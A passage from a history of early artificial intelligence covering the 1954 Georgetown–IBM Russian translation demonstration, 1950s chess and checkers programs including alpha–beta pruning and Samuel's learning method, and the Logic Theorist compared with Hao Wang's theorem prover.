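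"The relation" has its article because *otnoshyenyi-* has the code 151 and the next word, *dlyini*, has an ending with the code 25. Endings with that code usually become "of", so the rule in effect puts "the" before a noun that "of" will follow. It doesn't affect "magnitude" or "length" because Garvin gave the Russian words for these no equivalent with an article.

The Russian for "of angle" is *ugla* and for "of coal" is *uglya*. Garvin created an ambiguity by storing one stem for both words. If he had entered *ugla* and *uglya* as whole words, the program would not have needed a rule to tell them apart. Newspapers, however, presented the example as the machine resolving an ambiguous word.

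The verb *yavlyayetsya* was a harder test, because it really has several meanings. Garvin allowed two translations, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them using the second code of the word before the verb. "Vladimir" has 241, which gives "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". "Law" has 242, which gives "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science" but the word before the verb is "compounds", so Garvin gave "compounds" 242 as well. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The verb can also mean "is". If someone had added the Russian noun for "director" to the dictionary, these codes would have turned the Russian sentence for "Vladimir is the director" into "Vladimir appears director".

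### What the sentences left out

None of the sentences was a question, contained "not", or joined two clauses with a word such as "and" or "because". Nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Garvin stored the verbs whole, so the program never had to determine from a verb's ending who was acting or when.

Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so anyone translating into English must decide where they belong. Hutchins finds that the program had to make this choice for only four nouns: "relation", "quality", "price" and "science". Elsewhere, Garvin put the article in the dictionary entry itself, so *rink-*, for example, is translated as "the market".

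A case ending can correspond to several English prepositions, but Garvin assigned each ending only the one that seemed to him most frequent. In his 1967 assessment he also noted that the rules checked only adjacent words, chose between no more than two equivalents and reversed only neighbouring items. He still considered the experiment realistic because the program made the two basic decisions in translation, choosing words and arranging them. It made them only when an adjacent word was enough to settle the choice.

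### Which sentences could be extended

Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". Someone could put new nouns into these patterns without writing new rules. The sentences name eight products (gasoline, iron, copper, TNT, ammonite, dynamite, alcohol and starch) and six raw materials. With the verbs "is obtained" and "is produced", these make 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 possible sentences. The program could have translated all of them, including false ones such as "Iron is obtained out of potatoes".

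Garvin claimed that the program could handle any sentence within its narrow specifications, given the dictionary entries, which is fair for these patterns. But the program could not translate a statement that a compound does not dissolve, or that it dissolves when heated, and a chemist would soon need to write both. Hutchins concludes that the program did not cover even a substantial part of organic chemistry.

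The other 20 or so sentences dealt with politics, law, military affairs and everyday life. Garvin gave many of their words codes that suited only one sentence. The Russian for "angle of site", a gunnery term, is literally "angle of place of target". To avoid printing the last two words, Garvin gave the stem for "target" an empty second equivalent, which the program used when the preceding word was the one for "place". That entry would be useless in most other sentences about targets. But reporters preferred the general sentences to the chemistry, so newspaper readers mainly saw the part of the program that was hardest to extend.

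### Whether the demonstration was rigged

Before Sheridan wrote the program, Dostert and Garvin tested the rules on people. According to IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), government officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian followed the written instructions and arrived at the right translations. Macdonald reports that they used a set of cards and took about five minutes per sentence. The 701 took six or seven seconds, not counting the time spent punching cards. The hand test is good evidence that the rules produced the translations, since the people following them knew no Russian.

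Sheridan developed the program from ten sentences, then checked his assumptions on a larger sample. He says the machine translated 200 sentences at the demonstration, but IBM's figure is "more than sixty". The Globe and Mail reported that the machine "eventually" translated 200, so Sheridan may have included other runs.

Some rival researchers thought the computer must have stored complete sentences and printed them. Hutchins accepts this for the general sentences, but the published codes are evidence against it. The program assembled one of these general sentences, which begins "Magnitude of angle", from 13 entries. The output for eight of those entries depended on the codes of other entries. The program used these codes to choose the words "angle", "the relation" and "to", and to decide five times whether to print a preposition and where to put it.

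The better-founded complaint is that Garvin wrote the codes and chose the sentences together. Macdonald openly described the sentences as "staying within the vocabulary and the linguistic constructions planned for". A fairer test would have used sentences Garvin had not seen when he wrote the codes. Hutchins contrasts the 1954 program with a 1961 demonstration by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had by then left Georgetown to start a company. Her group showed excellent translations from *Pravda* but refused to try any other Russian text, which Hutchins considers a clear deception. The Georgetown–IBM program did what its published rules specified, but its success was little evidence of how well it would translate ordinary Russian.

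### Publicity and rivals

IBM's press release described an electronic "brain" and "an unqualified success". Newspapers printed Dostert's forecast as it was worded in the release, which also included his warning that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. Dostert also compared the program to the Wright brothers' first flight, calling it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation".

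The *New York Times* covered the demonstration on its front page, in a report reprinted in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994). The reporter saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that the machine translated about two and a half lines a second, but that was the speed of the printer. In a more sober editorial two days later, the same newspaper pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words and asked whether the translations would be stiff.

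Many researchers in the field learned of the project from the newspapers. They disliked the publicity and objected to showing a system so far from complete. *The History and Recent Progress of Machine Translation*, which describes work at Birkbeck College in London, calls it "a spectacularly publicized experiment" and apparently an isolated one, since the group had not published actively afterward. Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, supported the project but warned that the publicity had made the problem seem largely solved.

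### How Georgetown got its money

In June 1956, 29 months after the demonstration, Dostert got the funding he had hoped it would attract. Georgetown received a grant from the National Science Foundation, the US agency that pays for basic research, but the money came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director, Allen Dulles, was a friend of Dostert's. Hutchins puts the funding at about $400,000 over three years at first, and later nearly $1.5 million.

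The demonstration was one of several reasons for the grant. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics, in *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), traces the CIA's interest to 1951, when its scientists discussed a translating machine with James Perry of MIT. The agency wanted usable translations soon, even if they were far from perfect. By 1960 it estimated the available Russian scientific and technical literature at about 780 million words a year. People at Georgetown also thought at the time that Soviet work on translation had prompted the grant. The Soviet work owed something to Georgetown's program, because Soviet journals had described the program's rules in 1955 and Dimitrij Panov, who directed the Soviet project, had apparently seen it in New York.

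### What existed by 1960

With the new money, Georgetown assembled more than 20 researchers. They studied the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them. They could not agree on a replacement, so Dostert let several methods compete, and by January 1957 there were four groups:

- Lukjanow's group gave dictionary entries codes for their grammatical roles and associations, and compared these codes to analyse a Russian sentence.
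- Garvin's group worked out which words in a Russian sentence depended on which others.
- Michael Zarechnak's group analysed Russian in stages, from the parts of words to phrases and then whole sentences.
- A. F. R. Brown worked alone on French. He wrote procedures for one sentence, tried them on another, added whatever was missing and went on to the next.

Georgetown eventually combined Zarechnak's analysis with Brown's programming techniques. Brown's method directly addressed the weakness of the 1954 demonstration, because he tested the procedures he had written for earlier sentences on each new one. Hutchins's history describes the four methods but gives no comparable scores, so it doesn't show which translated best in 1957.

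The Soviet program ran on the BESM, a large computer in Moscow, and translated from English into Russian. Its first trials took place in late 1955, and a prototype was ready to show in 1956. Its vocabulary was still small, with 952 English words and 1,073 Russian ones, but it could choose among more than two equivalents for a word. For "much" and "many", it ran a series of yes-or-no tests with six possible results. If the preceding word was "how", it chose *skol'ko*. In "very much", it left "much" untranslated. For "in many cases", it chose the adjective *mnogiy* because "many" had a preposition before it and a noun after it.

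The BESM dictionary also recorded whether a word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, and the programmers kept the dictionary separate from the rules. They could therefore add vocabulary for a new subject without inventing codes for particular sentences. The group extended the program to several fields and tried it on literature, though this does not show that the literary translations were good.

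The US Air Force relied more heavily on dictionaries. In 1954 it paid for experiments at Harvard in which Anthony Oettinger used a magnetic drum to look up the meanings of Russian words. This gave a reader English words rather than finished sentences. An earlier experiment by Perry suggests that such output could be useful. As Chemical and Engineering News reported in *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), he copied the words of Russian scientific sentences onto separate slips of paper and shuffled them. A translator wrote the English for each slip, and Perry then put the slips back in the Russian order. Scientists who knew little about the subject could make sense of the result.

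In May 1956 the Air Force began work with Gilbert King on a photoscopic disk, which he had invented to store a large dictionary. Erwin Reifler's group at the University of Washington compiled a Russian–English dictionary for it. Reifler's entries could specify which English equivalent to use with particular neighbouring words and how to rearrange the phrase. This resembled Garvin's 1954 method but took account of two or three words on either side. By June 1960 the dictionary was on the disk, but according to the House committee, the full system was still at the planning stage. It was to read Russian print and produce its output automatically.

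## Game programs running by 1960

By 1960, computers had played complete games of chess and checkers. The chess programs lost to almost any experienced player. The best checkers program was stronger, and it improved with practice. Most of these programs followed the design Shannon published in 1950, although he never reported running it on a full-sized chess game.

### Shannon's two types of program

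Shannon distinguished two ways of using minimax and an evaluation function. A type A program examines every legal move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, then scores the final positions. He outlined ten routines for it. Six each list the moves of one type of piece, and the other four make a move, list all the legal moves, score a position and compare the results. Because the routines run over and over, they need little working memory. Shannon estimated 3,000 bits for a search three moves deep, about a twenty-fifth of one bank of tubes on the IBM 701.

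Looking three moves ahead for each side, or six plies, leads to about 10<sup>9</sup> positions. A machine that scored one position every microsecond, a rate Shannon called "very optimistic", would need more than 16 minutes per move. It would also play badly, because it would stop at the sixth ply even if one side was in check or an exchange was under way.

A type B program differs by following each line until the position is quiet and by examining only plausible moves. As a rough test for quiet, Shannon proposed checking whether any piece was under attack by a less valuable one, or by more pieces than defended it. The program would always look at least two moves ahead and never more than about ten. To select plausible moves, a second formula would give high marks to checks, captures and attacks and low marks to most quiet moves, and the pass mark would rise as the program went deeper. The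 program could then reject the best move because it looked absurd. For example, a player may leave a piece where the opponent can take it, having seen that taking it loses.

Shannon took the idea of searching only selected lines of play from human players. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and in one experiment the master considered 16 lines of play and only 44 positions. Shannon believed a type B program, which would search selectively, would play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed.

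This was a design, and he actually tried something much simpler. He played a few games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. According to the chess master Edward Lasker, he also got a small home-made computer to play positions with only a few pieces.

### How alpha–beta pruning saves work

Minimax examines many positions that cannot affect its choice. In this example, as in Shannon's small tree, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

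| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | +4 | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| C | 0 | +7 | +2 | 0 |

A full minimax search scores all nine positions and chooses A. Alpha–beta pruning makes the same choice after scoring six. The program first scores the three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White +1. The first two replies to B score +4 and −2. Black can choose the second, so B is worth at most −2 to White, whatever the third reply scores. That is less than +1, so the program drops B without scoring the third reply. The first reply to C scores 0, which is also less than +1, so the program skips the other two.

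In a deeper tree, the program keeps two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the highest score White can already be sure of, and beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. Once alpha equals or exceeds beta, the program can stop examining the current position, because one of the players has a choice at least as good earlier in the line.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program took B first, then C, then A, it would have to score all nine positions, since each move would turn out better than the one before. With the best order, a program searching a tree with 30 moves at each of four plies scores 2 × 30<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 1,799 final positions instead of 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000. Real programs fall between these figures, and using a heuristic to try likely good moves first makes the search faster without changing its result.

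A chess player who sees that a move loses the queen does not usually look for other ways in which it loses. Alpha-beta pruning similarly stops examining a move once it finds a reply good enough to rule the move out. Yet John McCarthy, quoted on Chess Programming Wiki, wrote that Turing, Shannon, the Los Alamos group and Alex Bernstein of IBM all missed the idea. He credited Arthur Samuel, Newell and Simon, and himself with approximations to it. He also recalled recommending it to Bernstein at Dartmouth in 1956 and failing to convince him. Others later proved that the full procedure gives the same answer as minimax.

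### Four chess programs compared

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, compared their own program with three earlier ones. The last column of the table gives their count of complete games, though Bernstein's program later played more.

| Program | Computer | What it searched | Time per move | Complete games by 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, early 1950s | None; Turing worked by hand | All moves and replies, then captures and similar moves | Uncertain | 1 |
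| Los Alamos, 1956 | MANIAC I | All moves for four plies, on a 6×6 board | About 10 minutes | 3 |
| Bernstein, 1957 | IBM 704 | Seven moves at each of four plies | About 8 minutes | 2 |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | JOHNNIAC | Moves proposed by separate goals, until the position was quiet | 1 to 10 hours (estimate) | 0 |

### Turing's game on paper

Turing wrote out rules for a chess program and, in 1952, carried them out himself in a game against Alick Glennie, a computer scientist in Manchester. He examined every move and every reply, and then followed only "considerable" moves, such as recaptures and captures of undefended pieces, until the position was "dead". He compared the value of the two sides' pieces first, and used mobility, king safety and similar features only to break ties. His rules therefore already avoided the worst fault of a type A program, stopping in the middle of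 an exchange.

Glennie, a weak player, won in 29 moves. He remembered the game as taking an afternoon. Later accounts often say that Turing took about half an hour over each move, which would add up to more than 14 hours.

Some accounts mistakenly describe this calculation as a program that ran on a computer. Paul Stein and Stanislaw Ulam wrote, in an account of the Los Alamos experiments reprinted in *Computers and Automation* (1957), that Turing's "machine" was easily beaten by its "trainer". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023) also includes Turing among those who had coded a computer to play. Turing began a chess program for the Manchester computer but never finished it. The chess program that did run there, written by Dietrich Prinz in 1951, could only solve problems in which White mates in two moves.

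### The Los Alamos program

The first well-documented program to play whole games of chess on a computer came from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Its MANIAC I computer carried out about 10,000 elementary operations a second. With 20 legal moves at each turn, looking four plies ahead produces 160,000 lines of play, too many for such a machine. Stein, Ulam and their colleagues therefore removed the bishops and the pawns in front of them and played on a six-by-six board. This roughly halved the number of legal moves, which divided the number of lines by about 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. MANIAC could then examine about 10,000 lines in ten minutes, with some 600 operations for each.

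The program was type A. It scored positions on material and mobility alone and counted a pawn as eight legal moves, compared with ten in Shannon's formula. The group wanted to find out how well a player could do with only these two principles.

MANIAC played three games. In the first, it played both sides. White moved a knight out and straight back, and Black later missed a forced mate, so the group adjusted the scoring. In the second, Martin Kruskal, a Princeton University physicist and strong chess player, played without his queen. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Kruskal "handily defeated" the machine, but Stein and Ulam's notes describe a closer contest. Kruskal was about to concede a draw when he thought of a better square for his knight. A weak move by the machine soon afterwards gave him the idea for a trap. He made a waiting move, correctly predicted the machine's reply, and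 left it with a choice between losing its queen and being mated. MANIAC calculated for 20 minutes before giving up the queen.

The third opponent had learned chess a week earlier for the experiment. MANIAC won by checkmate on its 23rd move, its only victory over a person in the group's account. The win was lucky, since analysis showed that the machine's sixth move should have lost. Stein and Ulam called this a "truly shocking weakness". Newell, Shaw and Simon judged the program about equal to a person who had played 20 games.

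Stein and Ulam thought the games tended to confirm the importance of material and mobility, though three games against such different opponents are little evidence for that. They planned to move to the full board, follow exchanges more deeply and add a rule about the king's safety. They were confident that the improved program would find a famous queen sacrifice that the American champion Frank Marshall played in 1912.

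In January 1957, ten months before Simon predicted a computer champion within a decade, they wrote that probably no machine would play even master chess "within the next 10 or perhaps even 20 years". They also mentioned a report in *Pravda* that a computer in Moscow had played some games but could not hold its own against a "good" player. The report did not explain how good that was.

### Bernstein's seven plausible moves

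Bernstein, a keen chess player, and three colleagues wrote the first program to play complete games on a full board. Like a type B program, it considered only selected moves, but it searched to a fixed depth. At each position it chose moves by going through a list of questions, beginning with whether the king was in check and whether either side could win material. Later questions concerned castling, bringing out pieces and moving pawns. It left the list once it had seven moves. It examined each of these, seven replies to each, and so on for four plies, then scored the final positions on material, mobility, control of squares and the defence of the king.

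A 1958 film, listed in the Computer History Museum's catalogue as *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704*, shows the program examining 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or about six a second. This is the whole tree for a search four plies deep with seven moves at each position (7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401). At that speed, examining 30 moves at every position would have taken about 40 hours per move, and Shannon's six-ply search would have taken more than five years.

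Selecting moves therefore made the game possible, but it meant that the program ignored about three-quarters of the legal moves in a typical position. If the best move came eighth on its list, a deeper search would not have found it. Alpha–beta pruning could have saved time without this risk. With perfect move ordering, the program would have had to score only 97 of its 2,401 final positions.

*The History of Computer Chess Part 4 Alex Bernstein Continued* quotes Bernstein as saying that his chess program played "a sort of respectable beginner's game" with an occasional "remarkably good" move. He told *The New Yorker* in 1958 that he had never lost to it. History of Information says that it could defeat an inexperienced opponent, but Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that, as far as they knew, it had not beaten anyone. The program still attracted a good deal of publicity. According to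 Chessprogramming wiki's *IBM 704*, photographers for *Life* hired an insured ivory chess set for a session with the computer and had to hire it again when the pictures failed, but the magazine never printed the pictures.

For some years programmers followed Bernstein in having programs examine only selected moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, this type B approach remained the more popular one until the 1970s, when faster computers and better search procedures made type A programs stronger.

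### Newell, Shaw and Simon's program

The program behind Simon's chess forecast began as a machine that Newell designed in 1955 to learn chess from a collection of rules of thumb (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992, *In Pursuit of Mind*). He published the design, but it never ran because computers of the time had too little memory. Shannon's searching program would have fitted easily, because it stored little knowledge about chess. Newell's design needed much more knowledge, and he wrote that its mechanisms were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work.

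Newell, Shaw and Simon returned to chess in 1957, after writing the Logic Theorist. Their chess program, often called NSS, ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. They wrote it in a language they had developed for handling lists of symbols, which made complicated rules easier to write but slower to run.

The program divided chess into goals, such as keeping material level, controlling the centre and bringing out pieces. Each goal had one routine that proposed moves, such as advancing a central pawn to control the centre, and another that judged the results. The program then examined the opponent's replies and continued until none of the active goals required it to look further. It compared positions on the most important goal first and went on to the next only if they were equal, instead of adding everything into one score. An advantage in the centre therefore could not make up for a lost knight.

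The program could also accept the first move that met a set standard instead of searching for the best. A human player who examines a few dozen positions cannot compare every possibility, and Simon thought people made many decisions by accepting the first option that was good enough. The group wanted the program to resemble human thinking.

When Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program, NSS, in the 1958 paper, it had not yet played a complete game. They reported that it was good in spots, mainly in the opening, and that they had not yet given it any goals for attack. So when Simon made his forecast in November 1957, his own group's program had not finished a game. Laird and Rosenbloom, who admired Newell's work, say that NSS "never did remarkably well". They credit it with alpha–beta pruning, while McCarthy called Newell and Simon's version an approximation.

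Hans Berliner, a chess master who later studied under Newell, was harsher. In a recollection on Chess Programming Wiki, he said that he had read the articles about the program at the time and laughed at the forecast because he saw nothing in them like master play. He pointed out that the program had never played a tournament game. Simon later told him that such predictions were useful because they set goals for the field.

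### Samuel's checkers program

None of the four chess programs learned from its games. Shannon considered this their chief weakness. He suggested a second program that would change the numbers in the evaluation function and keep the versions that won most often, but he didn't think any method he knew was practical. In June 1958 Bernstein and his colleague Michael Roberts still wrote only of "some glimmerings of ideas" for a machine that avoided repeating its mistakes (quoted in History of Information).

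Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running on an IBM 701 in the early 1950s. He added learning in 1955 and showed the program on television in 1956. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a later version for the IBM 704.

Samuel's checkers program looked at least three plies ahead. It looked further if the next move was a capture, the last move had been one, or a player could offer an exchange, so it seldom stopped halfway through a series of jumps. Edward Lasker, a chess master who said he played checkers worse than chess, described what this could do in a letter in Computers and Automation. He wrote that the program gave up one man and then two more, and that he was about to say something polite about the oversight when he saw that it would win back all three with a better position.

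Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the first, which he called rote learning, the program stored each position it searched, along with the score from that search. Suppose a three-ply search in a later game ended at a position that the program had already searched three plies deep. The program used the stored score there instead of applying the evaluation function, so the new search was in effect six plies deep along that line. It stored this result too, and a later search could then reach nine.

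Storage soon became a problem, so the program treated equivalent positions as one, kept those it used often and gradually discarded the rest. It also reduced the value of a win slightly for each ply it took to reach. Without this reduction, it might have kept choosing among several winning moves without ever finishing the game.

Samuel's collection grew to about 53,000 positions, taken from games the program played against people and itself, and from published games between masters. The program learned to play openings well and to recognize many won and lost endings early. It improved little in the middle of the game, where the same position rarely comes up twice. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice", well short of an expert.

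Samuel's second method, learning by generalization, was meant for positions the program had never encountered. The program's evaluation function multiplied features of a position, such as mobility or control of the centre, by weights and added up the results. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but it had to find the weights itself.

It did this by comparing two scores for the same position. The first came directly from the evaluation function, and the second from searching ahead and applying the function to the positions at the end. The second is usually more reliable, because some of the consequences have already been played out. Here is a simplified case with two features:

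- Mobility is +3 and has a weight of 2, which contributes +6.
- Control of the centre is −1 and has a weight of 4, which contributes −4.
- The direct score is therefore +2, but the search gives +10.

The direct score was too low by 8. This suggests that mobility, which counted in White's favour, should have had more weight, and that the centre, which counted against White, should have had less. A single position could easily be misleading, so the program kept a running record of how often each feature pointed in the same direction as the error and set the weights from that record. If a feature repeatedly proved little use, the program replaced it with one of the 22 in reserve.

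This method could fail if the program scored every position as zero, because its two scores would always agree and there would be nothing to correct. Samuel prevented this by giving the difference in pieces a weight that learning could not change. The program therefore always scored extra pieces as an advantage, and it learned which other features tended to lead to winning them.

Samuel's program played against itself for much of its training. One copy adjusted its weights after every move, and the other kept its weights fixed during each game. If the learning copy won, the other copy adopted its weights. If the learning copy did badly in several games, the program set that copy's largest weight to zero, a crude way to escape a bad combination of weights. AlphaZero, which mastered chess in 2017 by playing itself, also trained its evaluation to match the results of search and play, but it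 used a neural network instead of Samuel's list.

Samuel described a series of 28 games in which the weights changed erratically at first and then became steadier. By the end, fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". It was good in the middle game and weak in the opening and the ending, the reverse of the rote learner. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to beat its programmer in eight or ten hours of play.

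That conclusion was important because it contradicted the common belief that a program can do only what its author knows how to do. But it is weak evidence of the program's playing strength, because Samuel was one amateur, the other opponents' ratings are unknown, and the 28 games were training rather than match play. The program's well-known win over Robert Nealey came later, in 1962. The program learned its own weights from experience, but Samuel had decided which features it could choose from.

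### Chess as a test of intelligence

According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell took up chess because people regarded it as a difficult form of thought. In a 1958 paper, he, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The argument assumes that a machine would need the same abilities as a human player.

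Shannon had already written that programmers should suit a chess strategy to the computer, which is fast and accurate but poor at recognizing patterns, rather than design it "in our own image." Newell, Shaw and Simon instead tried to imitate human players, but their program was slower than Bernstein's and had no better results.

AI researchers often compared chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists breed because what they learn from it applies to other animals. In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2012) argues that the choice of chess shaped the field in ways nobody had intended. Researchers could measure progress by who won, so they put their effort into deeper minimax searches, which won games but explained little about how people think. McCarthy similarly complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might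 have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

The criticism fits the period after 1960 better than the programs described here. There were no computer tournaments yet, and the groups had different aims. Storing thousands of typical positions might have made Stein and Ulam's program stronger, but they rejected the idea because it would reveal little about the structure of the game. Samuel chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning.

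## Theorem provers running by 1960

In 1954, the year of the Georgetown–IBM demonstration, the logician Martin Davis programmed a computer in Princeton to decide whether statements about adding whole numbers are true. He used a 1929 algorithm that always reaches an answer but can take an enormous number of steps. In *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001), Davis recalls that the program's "great triumph" was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

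Davis describes two ways researchers could go on from there. They could imitate how people find proofs, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did with the Logic Theorist, although they had little more than anecdotes to guide them. Or they could use the standard forms to which logicians had already reduced reasoning, although Alonzo Church and Turing had proved that no algorithm can settle every question in predicate logic. Hao Wang took this second approach and tried his program on the same theorems as the Logic Theorist.

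### How the Logic Theorist looked for proofs

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive all of mathematics from logic. Their treatment of propositional logic starts from five axioms, including these three:

- (A or A) implies A
- B implies (A or B)
- (A or B) implies (B or A)

They also define "A implies B" as "not-A or B".

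The Logic Theorist's simplest method was substitution, which replaces a letter with the same formula throughout an axiom or a proved theorem. The program could also replace an expression with one that is equivalent by definition. These two methods are enough to prove theorem *2.01, "(P implies not-P) implies not-P". Substituting not-P for A in "(A or A) implies A" gives "(not-P or not-P) implies not-P". By the definition of "implies", "not-P or not-P" is the same as "P implies not-P", which completes the proof.

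Chaining joins two implications. To prove "P implies P" by forward chaining, the program starts from the left side and finds "P implies (P or P)", which is an axiom with P in place of both variables. It then has to prove "(P or P) implies P", which is another axiom. Backward chaining starts from the right side and finds the same two implications in the opposite order.

The program worked backward using detachment, the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "A implies B". To prove "P or not-P", it would look for a theorem in which something implies "P or not-P". An axiom gives "(not-P or P) implies (P or not-P)", so the program would then have to prove "not-P or P". By the definition of "implies", this is "P implies P", which was proved in the last example.

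Each formula that remained to be proved became a subproblem, and the program tried the same methods on it. A subproblem could be harder than the original goal, or even false, so the search might not find a proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared this approach with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which generates every possible proof until one ends in the desired theorem. They estimated that the algorithm would need thousands of years to prove theorem *2.45.

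They knew that a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, would settle such questions quickly, but rejected the method because it does not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Davis points out that in 1921 the logician Emil Post had in effect shown how to convert a truth table into such a proof, which the group apparently didn't know.

### From hand simulation to the JOHNNIAC

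In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. The program then existed only on paper, and family members and students acted as its components to test it. According to Shrager's detailed history, it was not yet running on a machine when Newell and Simon took it to Dartmouth that summer, though *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager 2026) also repeats the familiar story that they brought a working program. Newell and Simon described it as "essentially specified", and hand simulations suggested that it would prove the 60-odd theorems in Chapter 2 of *Principia*.

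The group revised the programming language and then ran the program on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer in late 1956 and early 1957. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, or 73 per cent, which was worse than the hand simulations had suggested. It ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14. Its makers knew that it could never prove one of the 14 and believed the same of another. It proved *2.45 in 12 minutes but stopped after 23 minutes without proving *2.31, which states that "P or (Q or R)" implies "(P or Q) or R".

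A later version is easier to find and easy to confuse with this one. Stefferud's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963) contains a complete listing that he rewrote for teaching. He added a new way of replacing parts of a formula and simplified features that were hard to explain. Shrager ran this version on a modern computer, so his results do not repeat the JOHNNIAC test exactly.

### Wang's procedure

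Wang wrote each problem as a line with an arrow in the middle. The line is valid if at least one formula to the right of the arrow is true whenever every formula to the left is true. His program found the leftmost connective ("not", "and", "or", "implies" or "if and only if") and removed it using one of ten rules.

| Formula | If it is left of the arrow | If it is right of the arrow |
|---|---|---|
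| not-A | Move A to the right | Move A to the left |
| A and B | List A and B separately | Make two lines, one with A and one with B |
| A or B | Make two lines, one with A and one with B | List A and B separately |
| A implies B | Make two lines, one with B on the left and one with A on the right | Move A to the left and keep B on the right |
| A if and only if B | Make two lines, one with both on the left and one with both on the right | Make two lines, one with A on the left and B on the right, and one the other way round |

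Theorem *2.45 says that "not-(P or Q)" implies "not-P". The program proves it in four lines:

1. not-(P or Q) → not-P
2. → not-P, P or Q
3. P → P or Q
4. P → P, Q

Removing the first "not" moves "P or Q" to the right. Removing the other moves P to the left, and the "or" then becomes a comma. No connectives remain, so the program checks whether any letter appears on both sides. P does, so line 4 is valid, and each earlier line is valid because the one below it is.

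When a rule produces two lines, both must be valid. For example, "P or Q → P" splits into "P → P" and "Q → P". No letter appears on both sides of "Q → P", so it gives a counterexample in which Q is true and P is false. Every step removes a connective, so the procedure always ends, with either a proof or a disproof.

Wang's program proved about 220 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia*, counting the axioms and definitions, which it also had to prove. The run took about 37 minutes, but the proving took less than three. The computer spent the rest of the time reading cards and printing.

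The procedure could still be very slow on some formulas. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* includes one with three letters, whose truth table has only eight rows. The formula uses "if and only if" 13 times, and each use doubles the number of branches, so the full proof has 2<sup>14</sup> − 1 = 16,383 lines. Wang estimated that the proof would take five hours to print, though the computer could find the answer in under 30 minutes without printing it.

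### Three seconds against twelve minutes

| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 |
| Theorems proved | 38 of 52 | All of about 220, including the same 52 |
| Time on *2.45 | 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Time on *2.31 | 23 minutes, without a proof | About 6 seconds |
| Form of the proofs | Steps from the axioms of *Principia* | Lines that lose their connectives one by one |
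| A formula that is not a theorem | Search fails, which settles nothing | Program finds a counterexample |

Wang's program proved theorem *2.45 about 240 times as fast as the Logic Theorist. Without printing, it needed less than a quarter of a second, which makes the ratio at least 2,880. Both ratios partly reflect the groups' different computers and the slow list-processing language in which the Logic Theorist ran. But Wang's program also proved two theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon thought their program could not prove, a difference that speed alone cannot explain.

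Wang expected readers to object that the comparison was unfair, "since the approaches are basically different", but he made it because he thought it exposed a fundamental inadequacy. Nobody needs a butcher's knife to kill a chicken, he wrote, yet Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed "even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". He also objected that they had chosen a hopelessly inefficient algorithm, the British Museum algorithm, to show that heuristics were better.

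He disliked the word "heuristic" itself, writing that people defined it as the art of discovery but often used it to mean merely a partial method with no guarantee of success. He preferred "strategy", and wanted to postpone such methods until researchers reached problems for which they had no efficient algorithm. He still accepted some guided search. One of the *Principia* theorems he tried allowed 27 possible substitutions, and he proposed choosing among them by looking for matching letters on the two sides of the arrow instead of trying each in turn.

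The groups also had different aims. Newell, Shaw and Simon were studying how people solve problems, and they would have learned little about that from a program that stripped out connectives. Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, notes that the Logic Theorist gave proofs in the style of *Principia*, while Wang's program took only the statements of the theorems and proved them in its own way. In his earlier history, Davis says he thinks Wang did not quite understand what the Logic Theorist was for, but adds that its makers invited the criticism by giving the impression that the British Museum algorithm was the only alternative to heuristics.

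Wang's method was plainly better at proving these theorems. The comparison does not show whether the Logic Theorist resembled human thinking, and neither program's record on propositional logic is much evidence of how it would perform on harder mathematics.

### Wang's step into predicate logic

The next five chapters of *Principia* use "all", "some" and equality. They contain 158 theorems, counting axioms and definitions, and Wang's program for them proved 139 in about an hour. Of the other 19, twelve failed because of defects he could easily correct, and seven needed some simple rewriting first. By November 1959 an improved program proved all 158 in about four minutes.

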